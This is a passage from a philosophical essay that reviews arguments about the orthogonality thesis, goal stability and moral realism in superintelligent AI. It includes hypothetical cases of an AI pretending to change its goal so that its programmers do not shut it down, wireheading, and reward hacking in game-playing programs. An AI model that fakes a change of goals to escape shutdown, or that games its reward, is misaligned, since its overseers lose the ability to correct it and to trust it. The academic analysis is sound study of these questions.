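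*Orthogonality*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point about humour in a dialogue between two birds. One bird explains that good jokes share some complicated property that our brains detect and that delights us. An alien could learn to calculate which jokes have the property without finding any of them delightful. Even if its calculations were more accurate than our sense of humour, they would give it no reason to tell jokes.

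Häggström's distinction therefore answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. People who accept the orthogonality thesis can say that the machine is able to think any thought but acts on the ones that bear on winning at Go, so the line follows from its goal.

If some things were more important than Go regardless of anyone's goals, the machine might discover this. The distinction does not settle whether that discovery could motivate it. Häggström accepts that much of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both learn and act on.

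### Whether one sense is enough

Häggström also rejects the division between general and instrumental intelligence. In his view, a paperclip maximiser does all its thinking, including about whether to keep its goal, in order to get more paperclips. He says he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal, so he proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample. Both premises of the argument then use "intelligence" in the same sense.

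This repairs the logic of the argument, but it does not show that the second premise is true. An ability can serve a goal and have other effects as well. A salesman who gets drunk with a client to win a contract is just as drunk as if he had done it for fun. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser might study ethics only to manipulate people, and we would still need some reason to think that its studies would leave its goal unchanged. Häggström's reason is that the agent would use its present goal to judge any possible replacement. The second premise depends on that reason, and calling all intelligence instrumental gives it no further support.

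Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to assume that nobody can reflect on final goals because no goal is better than any other. Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who relies on this assumption should say so and defend it. They add that such a person could call human extinction a risk only "in my ethics", and could not even discuss the matter with someone who welcomed it. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is very sceptical about objective moral truth himself, yet discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day.

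The other repair is to assume that an AI might see that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible but think it raises hard questions, such as whether anyone can have moral insight without moral motivation, and whether an AI with no motivation at all would be dangerous. They also say that anyone who makes this assumption no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

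That last claim seems mistaken, because this assumption is very close to what defenders of the thesis have meant all along. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be the best in the world at writing ethics papers and not care about acting on them. It would still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

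### What the authors said when readers objected

The two philosophers posted their paper on an online forum and asked readers to look for mistakes. The discussion that followed changed the disagreement.

One reader said that most people who worry about AI think only that a superintelligence *could* escape human control. Müller and Cannon replied that they had meant it definitely would, and agreed that the argument might not need so strong a premise. They also stressed that they were not denying the risk, but wanted a sound argument for it and had not found one. In the paper, they allow that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

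They then offered a more formal version of the argument. Its first premise is that there is an existential risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals. The second is that there is such a prospect. The conclusion follows without any change in the meaning of "intelligence". They said their concern was now whether one system could meet both conditions, which made the second premise doubtful.

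This objection differs from the one in the paper, because an ambiguous argument fails whatever the facts are, while a doubtful premise may turn out to be true. The authors explained their doubt by saying that generality comes in degrees. They thought that the fairly high degree a system needs to threaten humanity would rule out orthogonality. They took the condition that the AI "can have any goals" to exclude reflection on goals, but an agent that reflected on its goal and kept it would also meet the condition.

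Another reader proposed a simplified version of AIXI as a counterexample, since it would be superintelligent and its goal would never change. Someone replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, and the authors agreed. This is a fair answer if the question is what happens to agents that reason about their goals. It gives less support to the claim that danger requires such reasoning, because an AIXI with enough computing power could plan across every kind of environment without it. AIXI could extend its plans from the chessboard to the power station, and nothing in its design would lead it to question its reward.

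Müller and Cannon also admitted that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another or whether some goals must stay fixed for an agent to judge the rest. Without such a theory, it is hard to argue that an agent with enough breadth would come to reject its final goal. A person who gives up counting sand usually does so for the sake of something else she values, such as her friends or her health. Müller and Cannon would have to explain what could give a similar reason to a machine that had never valued anything except Go.

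### Definitions that include good judgement

We could avoid the dispute by defining intelligence to include judging goals well. The paperclip maximiser would then be unintelligent by definition, however good it was at making paperclips.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as health does. When we call behaviour intelligent, we partly approve of it, so anyone who defines the word has to decide what is worth approving of. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman has proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months, which a paperclip maximiser would want to do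 so that it could buy steel.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the view that intelligence is only a means to an agent's ends the "instrumentality thesis". They think that adopting this view is a choice, and that we could instead count the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. Machines with this ability could form their own views about the goals people gave them and dissent from those goals.

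*What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) drops the separation between intelligence and goals for another reason. It treats a system's purpose as what the system does, and holds that having a particular body already implies certain goals. We therefore cannot replace a mind's goal with a different one, because the goal is not a separate part. The paper counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. But this does not rule out a highly adaptable system with a body and a purpose that are bad for us.

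The usual reply to such definitions is that a new definition does not make a machine any weaker, as Yudkowsky said about his builder of Dyson spheres. Another page on the book's website, *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, compares such an AI to an excellent driver who does not want to go anywhere you care about. Redefining good driving to include choosing good destinations would not change where the driver goes.

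Armstrong shows how to state the issue so that the definition of intelligence hardly matters. He describes a superhuman AI as one that would do the best research, write the most successful novels, and run companies and motivate employees better than anyone else. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to detonate because people will die, and Armstrong asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. We can then ask, without using the word "intelligence", whether a machine could do everything in his description and have almost any final goal.

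Put this way, the question is about abilities, so it cannot be settled by definition. Dung argues that critics of the orthogonality thesis need to show that an agent must have certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that could lead to such an argument. Drawing partly on psychologists' findings on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, Railton thinks that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, engineers might not be able to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems.

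Railton does not claim that every superintelligence would be moral. Dung gives him the same answer he gives Müller and Cannon, that a machine could be sensitive to moral considerations without caring about them. I find this answer less convincing against Railton.

Responding properly to someone's pain might well include being moved by it, in which case anyone who learned the ability would also acquire the concern. Finding out whether learning really works like this requires experiments on people and machines, since redefining a word will not settle it.

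None of this refutes Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who are mainly asking what sort of machines people should want to build. They do not claim that a paperclip maximiser would be harmless. But the safety of a machine that can reject the goals people give it depends on its judgement, and if its judgement were bad, its independence would make it harder to control.

### Agents that act from practices

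In *After Orthogonality*, an essay published in the online magazine The Gradient in February 2026, Peli Grietzer argues that rational people do not have final goals and that rational AIs should not either. Everyone discussed so far has assumed that rational agents do have them. Grietzer thinks people act rationally when their actions fit into practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, which have their own standards of good work.

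Grietzer's main example is mathematics. Terence Tao has written that the best mathematics is part of a larger story and leads to more good mathematics. Grietzer concludes that a good proof is good partly because it builds on earlier good work and makes more possible, so it is neither merely a means to some later result nor valuable only in itself. He sums up this pattern as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, and a kind person promotes kindness by being kind.

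An agent devoted to Go as a practice would try to win by playing well, and bribing its opponent would not appeal to it because bribery is not good Go. It would not need to be more intelligent than AlphaGo+++ to behave so differently, only to care about something else.

*Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, an earlier version of the argument, drew the objection that the idea was circular. The answer was a formula, which also appears in the later essay. The agent gives each action a score for its own quality and another for the quality of the future actions it is likely to lead to, and adds the two together. Both scores have a ceiling, and the ceiling on the second is lower. Suppose that the ceilings are 10 and 3, and that an AI mathematician has three options:

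| Action | Quality as mathematics | Future mathematics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an excellent proof | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Write a slightly weaker proof that opens up a new field | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Seize the world's computers for later research | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The AI gives up a little quality now to open a new field, but it does not seize the computers. If the second score had no ceiling, seizing them might be worth 1,000, and the AI would do it.

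The formula takes the scores as given, so it is not circular, but its result depends heavily on how the AI assigns them. The seizure scores nothing for quality only if it does not count as part of doing mathematics. Grietzer recognises this problem and asks whether an AI is practising mathematics when it opens a programming tool, searches for new papers, or "harvests Earth for compute". He thinks a sensible boundary can probably be drawn, though not simply. He also imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that helps one couple devotedly and strips the Earth for computing power to do it better. He proposes that an AI should also be kind, honest and respectful in everything it does, so its designers would still have to give it those virtues.

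Not all practices promote something good, either. Grietzer allows that some kinds of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves. A blood feud seems to be an example. Each act of revenge gives the other family a reason to retaliate, so a skilled avenger keeps the feud going by taking part in it.

Grietzer's argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about what agents are possible. He accepts that agents that simply maximise something may well be a natural kind of agent, and that one can describe even the agents he proposes as maximising an odd-looking utility function. But he challenges the assumption that advanced AI systems will be structured like a paperclip maximiser. If he is right that the agents he proposes are natural and effective, designers have an alternative to searching for a final goal that would be safe to maximise.

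## Whether an agent that assessed its goals would change them

Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligent paperclip maximiser to ask whether its goal is worth having. Häggström agrees that it could ask this, since people can. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goal it ended up with, because an AI's goal is what it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would ask, but he expects that it would rarely, if ever, change its goal as a result.

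An agent needs a standard to compare two goals. It might use its current goal, or there might be moral truths that provide a separate standard and motivate any agent that learns them.

### Why a goal tends to win its own assessment

If the maximiser considers preserving ecosystems instead, it still wants only paperclips while it decides, so it compares how many paperclips each goal would lead to. If it expects to make a billion by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal. An ecosystem preserver that considered switching to paperclips would compare the number of ecosystems preserved, and it would keep its goal too. Both agents have assessed their goals without making a mistake in their reasoning.

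Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to protect its final goals from change "goal-content integrity" and considers it in some ways more fundamental than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself or move between machines may have no reason to avoid losing one copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

An agent with good goals would keep them for the same reason. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would commit murders after taking it, and he does not want anyone murdered. Few people would call Gandhi narrow-minded for judging the pill by the values he already has.

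Bostrom's prediction has some formal support. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose desires are chosen at random, and found that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their goals. A critic of the paper simplified one of its examples in an online discussion. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing the button, and the next day she leaves the wall half finished.

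On the first day Marian was painting, and on the second she no longer wanted a blue wall. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time. The critic replied that she did fail when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall painted and knew that it would not be unless she pressed it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and they hold that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal if it will no longer have that goal when the failure comes.

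Their conclusion is plausible if rationality is only coherence. Someone who intends an end but not the necessary means can become coherent by giving up the end, and nothing in the idea of coherence forbids this. But Bostrom's prediction is about agents that are skilled at bringing about what they want. Another participant in the discussion described two ways such an agent might add up the value of its future:

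- Σ V₀(sₜ), where it values every future state sₜ by the goal it has now
- Σ Vₜ(sₜ), where it values each state by the goal it will have at that time

An agent that judges a change of goal by its current goal will protect that goal. A paperclip maximiser does this because it wants paperclips to exist, not merely to be satisfied with how many there are, and a changed version of itself would make fewer. An agent that cared only about satisfying whatever goal it had would want to give itself one it could hardly fail to achieve, such as wanting the sky to be above the ground. Southan also said in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that the paper does not predict what AI systems will do. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect that a paperclip maximiser would give up its goal.

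### Lindenfors's objection

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not look beyond paperclips, find that preserving ecosystems was a better goal by some more fundamental measure of value, and adopt that goal instead. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal from the start would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a goal that is worthier by this measure, then pursue that one".

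This answer is right about the imagined machine, but it makes the prediction hard to test. Suppose engineers build a machine that makes paperclips for ten years, then reads some ecology and stops. On Häggström's account, the engineers were wrong about its goal. Yet they could not have discovered this by watching it work, because a machine with either goal would behave the same way until it found something worthier to do than make paperclips.

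Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) treat "wireheading" in a similar way in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. A wireheading agent discovers that it can tamper with the internal meter that records its progress, and sets the meter to a huge number. Miller and colleagues think it is better to say that a high reading was the agent's goal all along than that the agent abandoned its goal for an easier one.

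If we identify goals like this, it is nearly true by definition that an agent will not give up its final goal through reasoning. But the definition doesn't settle whether highly capable agents would have final goals that are fixed in this sense.

### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal will sometimes do best by changing it. Bostrom lists four main reasons:

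- Other agents may be able to see its goals. If they will not make deals with an agent they cannot trust, it might start to value keeping its commitments for its own sake, and let them check that it does.
- Others may have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate.
- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion.
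- Part of its goal may take up more memory than it is worth, because it covers a situation that will almost certainly never arise.

Häggström gives an example of the second reason. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. The captor can read the maximiser's goal directly from its code. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser expects more paperclips if it obeys, so it rewrites its goal.

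The maximiser ends up with the goal Lindenfors hoped for, but not because it discovered that ecosystems are worth preserving. A captor that wanted thumbtacks could just as easily have made it adopt the goal of producing thumbtacks. Häggström adds that the example seems to fail under functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail, since others have less reason to threaten an agent known to ignore threats.

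Miller and colleagues develop the idea that goals can be bargaining tools. They expect that in most cases where an AI wants to change its goal, it will believe the change would serve its old goal better, it will care how other agents treat it, and those agents will be able to see at least part of its goal.

They illustrate this with a story about a paperclip maximiser that has just reached human-level intelligence. Its programmers will probably turn it off, because its interests clash with theirs. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires.

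An example with invented numbers shows why this might make sense. Suppose that an AI that kept its goal would have a 10% chance of being left running by its programmers, and would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if it were. It expects 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 tonnes. With the mixed goal, it would make only 500 tonnes if it survived, but its chance of surviving would be 90%, so it expects 0.9 × 500 = 450 tonnes. The AI should therefore adopt the mixed goal, judged by its original one.

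The AI would do better still by pretending to change. If the programmers could not tell the difference, it would expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 tonnes. Miller and colleagues recognise this and think other agents would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. An AI that really had changed might rewrite its own code to make its goal easier to read.

The pressure on an agent to change its goals depends on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is far more powerful than any other agent to keep its goal, since it need not care how others treat it. An AI that faces a few powerful agents will probably make some changes. One that must compete with many equals to survive may give up almost everything it originally wanted.

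They conclude that the orthogonality thesis is ambiguous. Their strong thesis is that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. Their examples count only against the strong thesis. Yudkowsky uses "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction.

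Bostrom needs only the weaker claim to say that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. The argument that such an agent would be dangerous requires more, because an AI that ends up more powerful than everyone else probably starts out less powerful. In the story, the AI eventually becomes able to turn people into paperclips but no longer wants to, because it really did change its goals to reassure them. This is a reason for hope only if people can tell a real change from a fake one while they can still turn the AI off.

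These changes do not always make an agent nicer. An AI might adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers, or make itself a more convincing blackmailer. It might also avoid becoming too honest. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If everyone knows that the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If a raid does 10 units of damage and destruction does 100, the honest AI loses 50 units on average, while a known liar loses only 10.

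A series of sensible changes can even turn a goal into its opposite. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each giving half weight to the other's goal. A stronger AI that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants there to be no paperclips. To prevent this, it should have added a rule when it first changed its goal, forbidding any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But such a rule could make its new allies trust it less.

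### Why people revise their goals

People seem to change what they ultimately want, and not only because someone threatens or pays them. If intelligence explains this, we might expect a more intelligent agent to change its goals more.

Bostrom thinks people are often happy to let their goals drift because they do not know exactly what their goals are. Someone who gives up law for music may have learned that she never cared much about law, in which case only her beliefs about her goals have changed. But he accepts that people also change the goals themselves. A person who does not particularly like children may decide to have one, knowing that she will come to love the child for its own sake. She might already want to become someone who loves in this way, or she might want the experience of being a parent and accept the change as part of it. In both cases the change serves something she already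 wanted.

Häggström thinks humans revise their goals because they cannot see clearly what those goals are, so they try out different ones until something suits them. This also makes them easy for other people and their culture to influence. A paperclip maximiser, in his view, knows exactly what it wants, and the closest human example he can think of is a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose.

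The addict is an awkward example, because many addicts wish they did not want the drug. They may behave single-mindedly, but they still have other desires that they can use to judge their behaviour. An agent with only one desire would have no other desires to judge it by.

Dung suggests that people's final goals might be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. People do not revise these drives, so they would be no different from a paperclip maximiser. But people on hunger strike refuse food for a political cause, sometimes until they die. They still have the drive to eat, but it does not control everything else they do in the way the maximiser's goal does. Dung also suggests that intelligence and final goals may be separable in AI systems even if they are not in people, because AI systems and people are so different.

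If Bostrom and Häggström are right, people revise their goals because they have many desires and understand them poorly. Human behavior is therefore weak evidence about an AI with one clear goal, and better evidence about an AI with many goals that it only partly understands. Such an AI might change its goals a great deal as it reflected, though the result would depend on which goals it started with.

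### Learning what a goal means

An agent may also know its goal only by description. Wolfhart Totschnig, following Petersen, doubts that a superintelligence would stick to a rigid definition of a paperclip, and thinks it might instead consider what paperclips are for. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020) explains that Totschnig and Petersen find it hard to imagine a superintelligence that could not broaden its idea of a paperclip in this way. Dennis does too, but she is not convinced that a failure of imagination shows that no such being could exist.

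Whether the agent would broaden its idea of paperclips depends on how its goal is defined. If it wants as many pieces of bent steel wire of a certain shape as possible, knowing that people use them to hold paper gives it no reason to act differently. If it wants whatever its designers meant by "paperclip", it has a reason to find out what they meant. It might learn that they wanted only enough clips for their office, and stop after one box. Its behavior would then change, but its final goal would stay the same.

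Miller and colleagues give a clearer example of such a goal. An agent might want to do one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it finds a proof, its behaviour may change completely, but its goal does not need to change. At most, it might save memory by deleting the part that no longer applies.

Moral knowledge could affect an agent in the same way. An agent that wanted to do whatever is right, and mistakenly believed that making paperclips was right, would stop when it learned the truth. This could happen even if moral truths do not motivate everyone, because the agent wanted to follow them from the start. Its designers would have to give it a goal that refers to morality. Such an agent would have good reason to investigate moral questions, whereas an ordinary paperclip maximiser would not care about the answers.

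An agent can also discover that the object of its goal does not exist. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then finds out that there is no heaven. They call this an "ontological crisis", and think the AI might abandon its goal altogether. This is probably the clearest case in which an agent has a final goal only because it is ignorant. But the discovery does not determine the agent's next goal, which might be no better. The paperclip maximiser is unlikely to have this problem, because paperclips exist.

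Dennis also points out that an agent that would never knowingly change its goal may still change it by accident. Its model of the world will be imperfect, because a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world itself. It might install an upgrade that it expects to make it faster, and find that the upgrade has altered its goal. Real agents also have limited time, so they may choose an action that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. An agent that doesn't understand its own workings well enough may therefore lose a goal it wants to keep, and by the time it understood the mistake, it might no longer want to correct it.

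### Three claims about moral truth

So far the agent has judged goals by what it already wants. A moral realist may object that this is the wrong standard, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the right one. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström considered moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory that combines orthogonality with instrumental convergence. He later explained that realism is not enough to guarantee that a superintelligence will be moral. Two more claims have to be true as well, and an agent could go on making paperclips if any of the three were false:

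| Claim | What could happen if it were false |
|---|---|
| There are objective moral truths | The agent has no such truth to discover |
| Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them | The agent never finds out what they are |
| Any such agent that learns them will act on them | The agent knows what is right and does not care |

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but does not rule it out. Armstrong left moral realism out of his own defence of the thesis. He explains in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* that philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and whether it is true, and that nobody can currently settle these disputes by observation.

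Some of the claims are quite popular among specialists. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among those who work on metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65.35% accept or lean towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They are more divided on internalism, with 41.18% for it and 44.80% for externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it.

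These figures do not show how many people hold both views. If the same people answered both questions, the share who hold both could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. It would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Dung's claim makes sense because it is harder to see how a fact independent of anyone's attitudes could be certain to motivate everyone who learns it.

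The survey did not ask whether people can know moral truths. Dung says few philosophers today doubt that they can, but the history of moral disagreement gives some reason for doubt. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, describes a typical realist as thinking that sincere, unbiased people in good conditions are very likely to discover moral truths. Yet entire societies have rejected the moral beliefs that realists today are surest of. In the eighteenth century, for example, people watched and cheered as a man was tortured to death. A realist who believes those people were wrong has to explain why her own way of forming moral beliefs is more reliable than theirs.

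We cannot conclude from this that a superintelligence would fail to find the moral truth. Smyth argues that we have no way of knowing what perfectly rational and informed beings would believe, and that disagreement among real people is no evidence either way. If the right act is always the one with the best consequences, a being that knew every moral truth would have to know every consequence of each act until the end of the universe. Even a superintelligence could not know that much, although it might know enough to see that killing everyone would be wrong.

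A moral realist might compare morality to mathematics, which is also abstract. An AI capable enough to threaten people would have to understand a great deal of mathematics, and if it can discover mathematical truths by reasoning, perhaps it can discover moral truths too. But a false mathematical belief usually leads to a contradiction that a careful reasoner can notice, whereas a cruel moral view can be consistent. An agent that began by believing that only paperclips have value could make its opinions more and more coherent without having to give up that belief.

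### Knowing what is right without caring

The remaining claim, that agents act on the moral truths they learn, has several versions. On the strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Many internalists claim this only of people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. Many also think other motives can outweigh the moral one. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be stronger than any moral motive, so these weaker versions give little reassurance.

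Dung therefore grants the strong version and argues that even this would not make a superintelligence moral. His example is amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but are completely unmoved by it. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Some psychopaths may also be amoralists.

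Strong internalists do not usually deny that such a professor could exist, but they say that she is not making a genuine moral judgement when she calls an act wrong. On one account, she uses the word as if in inverted commas, to mean only that other people call the act wrong. On another, she lacks real competence with moral words.

On Dung's reading, internalism determines which statements count as sincere moral judgements but does not predict how anyone will behave. A superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist can deny that its statement was a sincere moral judgement, but this would not prevent the killing. Similarly, even if nobody can sincerely promise to repay a loan without intending to repay it, a bank can't infer from a borrower's promise that the loan will be repaid.

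Dung's reply works well against internalism as he defines it, but it is less clear that it works against what Yudkowsky calls universalist moral internalism, the view that knowledge of what is right motivates anything that understands it. This view is about understanding, and someone who holds it may not care which remarks count as sincere.

We can interpret this view in two ways. It might mean that we should not say an agent "understands" a moral truth unless the truth motivates it. Dung's reply applies as before, with "understanding" in place of "sincere judgement". The paperclip maximiser would lack understanding in this sense, but that would not make it less able to carry out its plans.

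The universalist might instead be claiming that, because of how minds work, no agent could learn to reason about morality as well as people do without coming to care about it. An amoral superintelligence would then be impossible, or at least it would have a weakness that people could notice and perhaps exploit. Dung's point about sincerity does not answer this claim, but the claim needs evidence, which the definition of a moral judgement cannot supply. The amoral professor would be a counterexample if she existed, and we would need to study real people to find out whether anyone can reason so well about morality and be so indifferent to it. Railton's suggestion that moral sensitivity and general learning depend on each other is a more cautious claim of this kind.

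A universalist might also say that some moral truths can be known only through experience. Perhaps nobody fully understands that pain is bad without having felt it. A machine that had never felt anything would then lack information that it could not get by reading. Bostrom allows for this sort of gap. The gap might explain why the machine was indifferent to suffering, but it would not make the machine less dangerous.

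Yudkowsky mentions that one could also keep universalist internalism by becoming a nihilist, on the grounds that a true moral argument would have to convince everyone and no argument convinces the maximiser. The maximiser would still be just as dangerous if one took this view.

### Where reflection could end

The possibility that moral truths motivate everyone also weakens Häggström's answer to Lindenfors. He had said that a machine that switched to preserving ecosystems could not have been a paperclip maximiser. He later admitted that this answer "has a bit of circularity to it". The answer assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending. If the Moral Realism Tall Order were true, no sufficiently intelligent agent could keep such a goal unless morality permitted it.

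Goal stability shows that an agent that judges everything by the number of paperclips will usually keep its goal, but not that an agent could become extremely intelligent and still judge everything this way. It is therefore not an independent argument against the realist. But a paperclip maximiser that considered rewriting itself would compare programs by how many paperclips they would produce, and Yudkowsky points out that it would never need to calculate whether a program was morally justified. So the realist has to explain how a moral truth could affect a decision that does not depend on it, or why nobody could build a highly capable agent that decides this way.

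Häggström responds to this uncertainty by assigning the Tall Order a probability between zero and one. Suppose someone gives it a 20% chance of being true, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it is false and zero if it is true. That person should put the overall risk at 8%. The possibility that a superintelligence would discover morality lowers the estimated risk, but it would have to be close to certain to eliminate it.

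Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture an agent's goal as moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects, and ask where it could come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it could rest only at the goal that morality prescribes. But there might also be a few dozen resting places, or none, in which case the agent would never stop changing its goal.

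Similarly, rain falling on hilly country runs down into one of several lakes, depending on where it lands. If goals are like this, designers need to know which of the goals that reflection can settle on would be good for people, and to start the AI with a goal that leads to one of them. They do not need to specify the perfect goal at the outset. They would also have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, since the AI would not keep just any goal they gave it.

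According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant chance, though he doesn't consider it the most likely outcome, that only some goals can survive reflection in powerful AI systems. Goals friendly to people might not be among them. For example, a system that retrained itself might be able to check its progress reliably only on goals that depend directly on what it senses, such as a reward signal. In that case, the orthogonality thesis would be false in a way that made AI more dangerous.

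Competition could also reduce the number of goals that last, without the surviving agents learning anything about what is worth wanting. Miller and colleagues imagine many AI systems that have the same technology, compete for the resources they need to survive, and do not agree to limit the competition. Any system that keeps more of its original goal than its rivals do will be slightly worse at winning allies, and will die out. The survivors might all end up with nearly the same goal, whichever best helps them influence one another. If aggressive agents do well among passive ones but badly among their own kind, a mixture of the two might survive instead.

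Even if every superintelligence adopted the morally right goal, people might not like the result. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that considers what would happen if the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximized. An AI acting on this would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the AI would convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies. But this would be possible only if people could still choose the AI's goal. If the Tall Order were true, the AI would do what was morally right, whatever its designers preferred.

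## What trained AI systems show about knowledge, capability and goals

Nobody has built a paperclip maximiser, but engineers train highly capable AI systems and can study their behaviour. If learning to solve hard problems also tended to give a system good goals, we might expect to see signs of it there.

### Training a system to pursue almost any reward

Dung thinks current training methods support the orthogonality thesis. Developers train most leading AI systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and actions that score well become more likely. Dung argues that developers can train a system to be excellent at earning almost any reward, however pointless, as long as the system receives the reward often enough to learn from it.

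Developers often reward the wrong behaviour by accident. Programs trained to play video games sometimes learn to collect points without playing the game properly, for example by going round in circles forever. They are very good at what the training rewarded, even though nobody wanted them to do it.

This argument treats the reward function as the system's final goal. Dung uses "goal" in an undemanding sense, in which attributing a goal to a system describes a pattern in its behaviour. But training can leave that pattern unclear. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always a green door. The program might learn to look for exits or for green doors, and it would earn the same rewards either way. The developers would find out which it had learned only when they tried a maze with a red exit. They can therefore choose almost any reward function and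 still not know what goal the program will learn.

A program can master one game by maximizing its score, but a superintelligence would have to solve many kinds of complex real-world problems. Dung leaves open whether only some reward functions can teach a system to do that. If so, a system with those abilities could have been trained only with certain rewards, which would indirectly limit its goals. Dung is also unsure how far his argument extends beyond reinforcement learning, because some philosophers deny that a system trained only on examples can have goals.

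A writer on an online forum uses the game Minecraft to show that some rewards train programs better than others. A program rewarded only for winning will rarely learn to win. Developers get better results by rewarding it for exploring and gathering materials, which they don't value for their own sake. This counts against Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, at least for systems trained this way, because some goals make it harder to produce a capable agent. However, exploring and gathering materials are no kinder as goals than winning.

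### Why goals and abilities might develop together

Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning depend on each other would partly answer Dung's open question. As Dung points out, engineers would then be unlikely to produce an amoral superintelligence by ordinary methods, even if one were possible, and this would weaken the case that AI threatens human survival. The hypothesis also roughly predicts that training that damages a system's moral conduct should damage its problem-solving too.

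Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, which learn from human writing. He starts from the "frame problem", the difficulty of working out which of an action's countless possible consequences matter. Someone choosing a product might care about 24 things, such as its price, safety and appearance. Even if each could only be satisfactory or unsatisfactory, there would be 2<sup>24</sup>, or nearly 17 million, combinations to consider.

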